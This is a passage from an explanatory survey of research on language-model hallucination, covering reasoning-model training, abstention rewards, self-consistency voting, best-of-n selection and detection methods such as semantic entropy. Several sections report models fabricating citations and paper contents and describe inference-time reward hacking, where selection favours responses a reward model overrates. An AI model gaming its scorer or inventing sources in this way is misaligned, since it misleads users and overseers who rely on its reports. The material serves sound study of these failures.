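Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually reward them for the final answer during training. A chain of reasoning that includes a false statement can still reach the right answer and receive the full reward. Training then makes the false statement more likely, along with the rest of the chain.

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) found that this kind of training significantly increased hallucination, and they attributed the increase to three causes. The training signal is noisy, because each update depends heavily on which answers the model happened to sample. The model also has to keep some randomness in its choice of words to find better solutions, and this randomness produces errors. Finally, training can settle on a poor strategy that earns some reward and that small changes don't improve. Their remedy,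 Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each reasoning step against supplied evidence and adjusts the credit for the words in that step. It reduced hallucination and raised reasoning accuracy in Qwen2.5 and Llama models, but a developer may not have the evidence it needs for an ordinary request.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from April 2025, are the best-known case of capable new models hallucinating more than an older one. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

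| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, hallucinated | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more right ones and more wrong ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. If both columns are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Compared with o1, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. But o3 was also wrong on a larger share of its attempts, 36% against 25%. OpenAI expected the smaller o4-mini to know less and hallucinate more, but said it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

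Later results suggest that reasoning does not by itself increase hallucination. Fan and colleagues tested several models with and without reasoning in long conversations where the models had to cite sources. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2, while the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed, from 76% to 77%. On short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned, while the DeepSeek model tended to abstain less.

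More reasoning did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% from low to high effort. When models reasoned more, they wrote longer and more detailed answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

These comparisons measure the effect of reasoning while a model answers, whereas Li and Ng measured the effect of training a model to reason. Both findings can be true, since training could make a model more likely to guess while extra reasoning helps it catch some of its guesses.

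### From short answers to long ones

A model that has learned to abstain on short questions has a harder task in a long answer, where it must leave out only the claims it is unsure of. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models, with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on both kinds of task. On short questions, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing scored better on average than refusing if the chance of being right was above 10%. A long answer scored 1 only if a language model found support for every claim in it, with small deductions for garbled text and lack of detail.

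On short questions, the results closely match what the reward encourages. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, far below the threshold, and 71% incorrectly. After training, it answered 13% incorrectly and still got about 2% right. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, wrong answers fell from 66% to 29% and right answers rose from 34% to 45%.

For long answers, Wang and colleagues report the number of claims and the share that are correct, which can be multiplied to get the number of correct claims. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on FactScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks open questions on many topics. The reward covered only the answer in one version of the training, and both the answer and a summary of the model's reasoning in the other.

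| Test and training | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FactScore, answer only | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| FactScore, answer and summary | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact, before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, answer only | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact, answer and summary | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

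The share of correct claims rose in every case, but the same training was much more useful for biographies than for LongFact. With the summary included, the model's biographies had about 10 fewer wrong claims and one more correct claim. On LongFact, where most claims were already right, the model's answers lost 6 correct claims and about 2 wrong ones. The all-or-nothing reward, like that of Binary RAR, probably explains this.

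On FactScore, the share of answers without any errors rose from 5% to 44% after training. But Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims, and the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. It therefore gave informative, error-free answers to roughly 14% of the questions.

One study claims that the caution a model learned on short questions carried over to long ones, but its experiment cannot establish this because the training included long questions too. A proper test would train a model on short questions alone and then ask it for biographies. There is better evidence for carryover in the other direction. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model on ordinary chatbot conversations and greatly reduced its wrong answers to short questions.

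The side effects also differed between models. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 49% to at least 65%. Qwen3-4B stayed at 63% when the reward covered the summary and fell to 55% when it did not. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problems they trained on were worse than those Qwen3-4B's developer had used.

### Search agents

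A search agent looks things up over several steps before it answers, so what it can answer depends on what it finds. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that combine several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They added unanswerable questions to the training set, the same remedy that had worked in mathematics.

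Here the effect depended on whether the model had first imitated 5,000 searches by a larger model. Versions that had done so abstained on 0.1% of test questions when 10% of the questions in their reward training were unanswerable, and on 1.8% when 30% were. Versions that skipped the imitation stage abstained on 6% of test questions with the 10% mixture and on 52% with the 30% mixture, but in the latter case right answers fell from 47% to 31%. The 10% mixture, which had restored refusals in mathematics, was therefore nearly useless for this agent, and the 30% mixture either still did little or made the model give up too often.

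A fixed reward for abstaining worked after the imitation stage, but without that stage even a reward of 0.05 made the model abstain on almost everything. Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question. They first measure how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly. If that share is $p$, abstaining earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so this credit is also the threshold for answering. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting that worked best, a question the model usually gets right half the time has a threshold of 13%, and one it gets right 5% of the time has a threshold of 45%. On the harder question, the agent should answer only if its search has turned up something useful. A further correction lowers the reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected.

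| Training after imitation | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed credit of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Credit set for each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adjustable credit removed about as many wrong answers as the fixed one and kept 4 points more right answers. But the developer has to measure the success rate on every training question beforehand and choose a suitable $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues tested only one size of model, on three sets of similar questions, so they have shown that a reward can be fitted to this task, but not that the resulting caution carries over to other tasks.

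### Long conversations

In a conversation, each of the model's replies depends partly on its earlier ones, so an early mistake can spread. *HalluHard* contains 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge opens the source, including PDF files, and checks whether it supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, it is the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or similar item.

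| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| The same with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| The same with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

These models are about a year old. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so the rates are not comparable with those from tests that only check whether a claim is true. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

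A low error rate on an easier test evidently does not carry over to a harder one. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models can get their error rate down to about 1% without searching on LongFact, which covers well-documented subjects. In *HalluHard*, which asks for the contents of specific papers and guidelines, 87% of the claims that GPT-5 made about research papers failed, even with reasoning switched on.

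On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2, that figure was 52%. The models could find a real paper and then invent its contents, partly because they could not open PDF files from the links they found. Search did not improve GPT-5.2's results on law or Claude Opus 4.5's on programming.

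In the subjects that required citations, hallucination became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In programming the rate fell, because users tend to begin with a broad request and then ask about a single function or fault, which leaves less room for fabrication. The risk therefore depends more on whether later answers build on unchecked earlier ones than on the length of the conversation.

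### Newer models and undisclosed training

Among the newer models on AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it does not get right, and Gemini 4 Carbon to 4%. How much that difference matters depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model with a 4% rate needs 68% accuracy to match Fable's score of 67. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable's score falls to 43, and the model with a 4% rate needs only 49% accuracy to match it.

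The scores do not seem to come from memorising the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models in October 2026 the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. Whatever the developers did carries over to new questions of the same type. The benchmark cannot show whether their work also carries over to biographies, long conversations or searches.

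A developer's reported improvement can reflect several changes at once. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer replies with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did. OpenAI had also tuned the update to give shorter answers. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, cutting replies from 30 claims to 10 would lower the share of replies with an error from 45% to 18% without making any claim more reliable.

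Such comparisons can seldom show whether reward training caused an improvement, because developers rarely disclose what each training step did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". The card for o3 and o4-mini, published 17 months earlier, contains the same sentence. The newer card also credits improvements in the model's alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining text to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. With so many changes, a lower hallucination rate could come from better knowledge, shorter answers, more abstention or a better reward. To separate these causes, a developer would have to publish how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained before and after each step, on tasks that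 the step did not train.

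## Choosing one answer from several samples

Anyone can use repeated sampling without knowing how the developer trained the model. The user usually wants one answer, so a program has to pick one of the responses or build a new one from them. Self-consistency picks the most frequent answer, so it fails when the answer the model gives most often is false. Best-of-n picks the response that another model scores highest, so it fails when those scores are misleading.

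### Voting on short answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency for questions that take several steps of reasoning.

1. The prompt contains a few worked examples, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The model responds to the same question 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
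3. A program extracts the final answer from each response, for example the number after "The answer is", and ignores the reasoning.
4. The program returns the most frequent answer.

Voting is based on the idea that several correct lines of reasoning often lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, compared with a single response at temperature zero. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The accuracy of a much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

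Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the response, adjusted for length. This did no better than simple counting, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

The right answer can win a vote without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% of the time each. A vote of five samples, with ties broken at random, is right 51% of the time, and a vote of 100 is right about 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a single wrong one 50% of the time, with the rest scattered over other answers. A vote of five is then right about 30% of the time, no better than a single sample, and a vote of 100 is right about 1% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows,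 the more probable of two answers almost certainly gets more votes, whether it is right or wrong.

Voting reduces the randomness in a model's answer but doesn't add knowledge. If a model's guesses about a stranger's birthday are spread over the whole year, the most common guess is little better than a random date. Voting still returns that date unless the developer adds a rule to abstain when the samples disagree.

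*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that voting breaks down when there are many possible answers, because the votes scatter. On 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases, a vote among 20 answers was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. But if the model repeatedly gives the right diagnosis and its mistakes are all different, the right diagnosis can win even with a small share of the votes.

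### What voting does to each question

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affected accuracy on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond test. With 64 samples per question, voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

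Both results are possible because the gains can be larger than the losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a question the model gets right 20% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points on one the model gets right 40% of the time. For someone who asks many questions, the average matters more than the number of questions that got worse, so voting still helped a little. But on the questions where it hurt, voting made wrong answers more consistent, so a user who repeats the whole vote to check an answer will probably get the same wrong one.

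Someone who knew the right answers in advance could have raised Qwen's accuracy to about 49% by choosing the best number of samples for each question. Bahuguna tried two practical rules for deciding when a few samples were enough, one based on agreement among the first samples and the other on the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither was noticeably more accurate than always taking 64 samples.

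A better way of choosing can help only if the right answer is among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics problems to three open reasoning models and took 16 samples for each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. Perfect selection would therefore have added about nine percentage points, correcting only 43% of the wrong votes.

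Ma and Zhang then generated eight further answers and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Help from a more accurate model corrected up to nine per 100, but the combination did not clearly beat the more accurate model on its own.

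### Voting on long text

A program can count votes only if it can identify which answers match. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to match, but two biographies of the same person almost never have the same wording, even if they contain the same facts.

One solution is to let a language model judge which responses agree. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the model writes eight responses, receives them all in one prompt, and picks the one most consistent with the rest. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L got 90.2% of answers right with this method and 90.4% when the most common answer was chosen by counting. On TruthfulQA, where counting is impossible, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%.

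More samples do not always help, because the model has to read them all. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen, Aksitov and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16. The order of the responses made little difference to PaLM 2-L, but in later experiments other models tended to pick whichever response came first. The method also returns one whole response, including any false claims in it.

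Atomic self-consistency votes on parts of responses instead of whole responses. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) split 50 responses into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings. They discarded the small groups, and the model combined one sentence from each remaining group into a new answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct short answers, ChatGPT's ordinary responses contained 37% of the reference answers, while the combined responses contained 44%.

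Most of that gain came from combining responses rather than from voting. When the researchers chose the same number of groups at random, the combined answers still contained 43% of the reference answers. Voting mattered more on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names. With random groups, 12% of the listed names were right, compared with 23% when the program kept the large groups. But ChatGPT's ordinary lists were already 21% right, so the method mainly made the lists more complete. They contained 20.5% of the correct names, up from 14%. The 50 responses together contained 40%, but many correct names appeared in too few responses to be kept.

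Integrative decoding lets the samples vote on each token as the model writes. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, first draw up to 16 responses. For each response $r_j$ they build a new prompt, which contains the question $x$, that response, and the question again. The model processes all these prompts in parallel, and the next token is the one with the highest total log-probability:

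$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_j \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$$

Every copy then continues from the same token, so the process produces a single text. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token is unlikely to be chosen if it is very improbable given even one of the earlier responses. This should remove details that appear in only one sample.

Cheng and colleagues asked six models to list five achievements for each of 250 computer scientists and had GPT-4 check the statements against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of correct statements.

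| Model | One response | Universal self-consistency | Integrative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.2% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% | 27.9% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 28.7% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 28.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.2% | 42.2% | 52.4% |

The two models that had the least knowledge improved the least, as expected with any kind of voting. Even with Gemma 2, nearly half the statements were wrong. On LongFact, which covers better-known subjects, integrative decoding made answers more complete without making them less accurate. Rival methods, in which the model extracts the common points and rewrites them, often lost many correct facts. One raised the share of correct facts in Llama 3's answers from 90% to 92.5% but lowered their completeness score from 71% to 47%.

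Integrative decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

### Keeping the response with the highest score

Best-of-n works on text of any length, because the reward model scores each of the $n$ responses separately. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the right answer only has to appear among the samples, so it need not be common. In the earlier example, where each sample has a 30% chance of being right and voting picks the wrong answer, ten samples contain the right answer 97% of the time, and a perfect scorer would then pick it.

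Selection changes the distribution of answers even though the model stays the same. Suppose that no two responses have equal scores, and that a certain response scores higher than a fraction $u$ of everything the model might write. Best-of-n makes this response $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model:

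$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a drift of 0.8 for 5 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so drift grows slowly with the number of samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound when the model has only a few possible responses. For example, if a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the drift cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples the program draws.

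### Why the highest score is misleading

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions. The response with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated, just as the highest bid often comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value.

If a score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality is

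$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \mu + (\text{score} - \mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and the errors average zero. If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This kind of error wastes half the apparent gain, but a higher score still means a better response.

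Drawing more samples can lower quality when the reward model greatly overrates a few rare responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented reference so convincing that the reward model scores the response above every honest one. Best-of-n returns such a response whenever the samples include one, which happens 1% of the time with ten samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the gap between best-of-n and the best possible policy grows with the square root of $n$ times the reward model's error.

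Best-of-n can also make a model guess when it would usually abstain. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%, and the reward model scores a confident guess higher than "I don't know". With five samples, at least one is a guess 67% of the time, so the user gets a guess more than three times as often as with one sample.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these to select responses, and checked the results against the large one. With $d$ for the square root of the drift, the large model's score followed the curve

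$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

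The experiment measured agreement with a simulated rater, so it does not show how many answers were true. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) partly addresses this by using GSM8K, where each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy again rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and a more cautious scoring method prevented the fall. DPO has the same weakness, although it uses no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of DPO and related methods.

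Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once. If it rises and then falls, a developer can find the best $n$ on a test set and use that value, but this requires reliable judgements of the true quality of the test responses.

More preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

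$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the drift, $M$ the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Leaving $p$ aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

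### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Another method is to keep sampling until a response passes a check. With a perfect check, such as a proof checker that never accepts a false proof, more attempts can only help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied imperfect checks. They had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it.

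Suppose each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. The accepted program is then right 80% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts. On a harder task, the chances might be 1% and 5%, and the accepted program would be right only 17% of the time.

On easy tasks, the model usually produces a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is less likely to be correct. If an accepted program scores 1 point when correct and −1 when wrong, the average score is 0.6 on the easier task and −0.67 on the harder one. A developer should therefore give up after a few failures, even if sampling costs nothing. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was often below ten attempts, and that it was zero with a weak model and a high penalty for errors.

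Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. People wrote the tests in this experiment, and the results might differ with tests written by a model. For facts about the world, the check is usually a web search or another language model, and either can miss a false claim.

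### RLHF and the best of five

RLHF and best-of-n can use the same reward model. RLHF trains the language model to write the kind of response that best-of-n would select, so a user needs only one sample. Khalaf and colleagues analysed a version of best-of-n in which the number of samples varies at random. They found that its distribution of responses is almost identical to the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the two have the same average score.

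RLHF may improve responses no more than choosing the best of a few samples. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. They report that RLHF did only about as well as sampling five responses from the imitation-trained model and keeping the one with the highest reward. They say this in one sentence and give no figures, so it is weak evidence for the exact number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n in their experiment, so which method does better probably depends on the reward model and the training.

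If the result holds more widely, much of the benefit of RLHF comes from raising the probability of good responses that the model could already write. That is still useful, because training happens once, while best-of-five needs five responses to every question. But if none of the samples contains the true date of a stranger's birthday, neither method is likely to produce it. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident guesses will also lead both methods to favor them. Applying best-of-n after RLHF with the same reward model therefore provides no independent check, and it further favors whatever responses that reward model scores too highly.

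Shen and colleagues saw this kind of decline during training. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell. They inspected responses that the reward model had rated above the best of the earlier samples and found that many were worse. How long scores kept improving depended on the source of the reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, scores improved throughout training. They improved until about step 2,800 where a model compared the response with a known right answer, and until about step 2,100 where the reward came from preferences alone.

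Voting doesn't use a reward model, so it avoids these errors, but RLHF can still weaken it. Shen and colleagues found that the model's responses grew less varied throughout training. As the responses become more alike, a wrong answer that used to be one of several can come to win every vote.

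## Measuring disagreement between samples to detect fabrication

A vote among ten samples returns the most frequent answer, whether that answer got ten votes or two. Several detection methods use the split itself to estimate whether a model is making its answer up. The argument for them has two premises:

1. If a model has learned a fact, its samples agree on that fact.
2. If a model is inventing an answer, its samples differ, because nothing in its training favours one invention over another.

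*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about him will give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model has little information to use, so it spreads the probability over many professions.

Each premise has exceptions. A model that knows several correct answers to a question may give a different one each time, which causes a false alarm. The second premise fails for self-consistent errors, where the samples all agree on a wrong answer.

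### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Manakul and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no database of facts and works on models that return only text, without token probabilities. They tested their method on Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote about 238 subjects, mostly people.

1. The model writes the passage at temperature zero.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
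3. ChatGPT receives one sentence from the first passage and one of the 20 others, and answers whether the other passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1.
4. The average over the 20 passages is the sentence's score. If 15 of them do not support it, the score is 0.75.

This was the most accurate of five versions. Another replaces ChatGPT with a small entailment model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. The version that needs the least computation only counts words, and flags a sentence that contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

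Annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, 33% as partly wrong and 40% as entirely invented. The table gives each method's average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are flagged correctly, averaged over all thresholds. The second column covers a harder task, finding entirely invented sentences in passages that are not invented throughout.

| Method | Any false sentence | Entirely invented sentence |
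|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 73% | 30% |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83% | 39% |
| Rarest word | 86% | 41% |
| Entailment model | 93% | 45% |
| ChatGPT as judge | 93% | 53% |
| ChatGPT as judge, with the real Wikipedia paragraph | 94% | 65% |

The scores in the first column look better than they are because 73% of GPT-3's sentences were false, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Still, comparing the model's responses with each other found false sentences about as well as comparing them with Wikipedia did. On the harder task, comparing them with Wikipedia was clearly better.

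The method has two weaknesses with long text. A sentence can mix true and false claims, and a single score does not show which claim is doubtful. A true detail also counts against the sentence if the other passages happen to leave it out.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Short answers are easier to compare, but their wording still varies. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over possibilities. Plain entropy treats every wording as a separate possibility, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning and then computing the entropy over the groups. The version Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 works as follows.

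1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A program takes the answers in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new one joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. The program works out each group's share of the probability, $p_c$, and computes

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "He was born on 3 July" entails "He was born in July", but not the reverse, so these answers go into different groups. The comparison includes the question, because the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. Either a general language model or a small entailment model can make these judgements.

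The standard version weights each answer by the model's token probabilities. A discrete version only counts answers, so a group containing seven of ten answers has a share of 0.7. It performed about as well, and it works with models that return only text. The table shows the discrete version's results for ten samples, in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

| Sizes of the groups | Sum | Semantic entropy |
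|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 0.80 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

Each question gets one score, which is the same for all its sampled answers. In the second row, the score is 0.80 whether the user sees an answer from the group of seven or the one that matches no other, and it would still be 0.80 if the correct answer were in the group of two.

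### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary math word problems (SVAMP). They left out the passages that accompany some questions, because the models made too few errors to study with them. The six models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's main answer against a reference answer.

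| Detector | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

For the second row, the model saw its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples before judging the main answer. Semantic entropy needed no examples and still did better.

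Semantic entropy is useful with an AUROC of 0.79, but it still ranks the wrong answer as more reliable than the right one in about one in five pairs. The averages for different model families and sizes all fell between 0.78 and 0.81. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reported AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.84 for semantic entropy on the same five datasets.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect confabulations, not systematic errors. Their test counted both kinds of wrong answer, so the method's AUROC for confabulations alone is probably higher. They write that when entropy is low, a user can be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error.

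### Splitting a biography into claims

A paragraph contains many claims, and two samples may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence does not help much, because one version may describe a person's family and the next their profession, so the samples differ even if the model has high confidence in all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions.

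1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the specific fact.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

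Suppose a biography gives a chemist's birthplace as Leeds, and one of the questions is "Where was she born?" If the three new answers are Leeds, York and Hull, then counting the original Leeds, the groups have sizes 2, 1 and 1, and the entropy is 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. If all three are Leeds, the entropy is zero. Because every answer addresses the same detail, a true detail no longer looks doubtful just because other versions of the biography would leave it out.

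The researchers tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. Rejecting the claims that semantic entropy rated most suspect also left a more accurate set than using either of the other methods, until 20% of the claims had been rejected. Beyond that, one of the other methods was slightly better.

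Most mistakes came from the second step, because the questions sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The test was also small, and all its texts were biographies, where most claims have a single correct value. The procedure needs 18 new answers for every claim, so the computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the text.

### Acting on a warning

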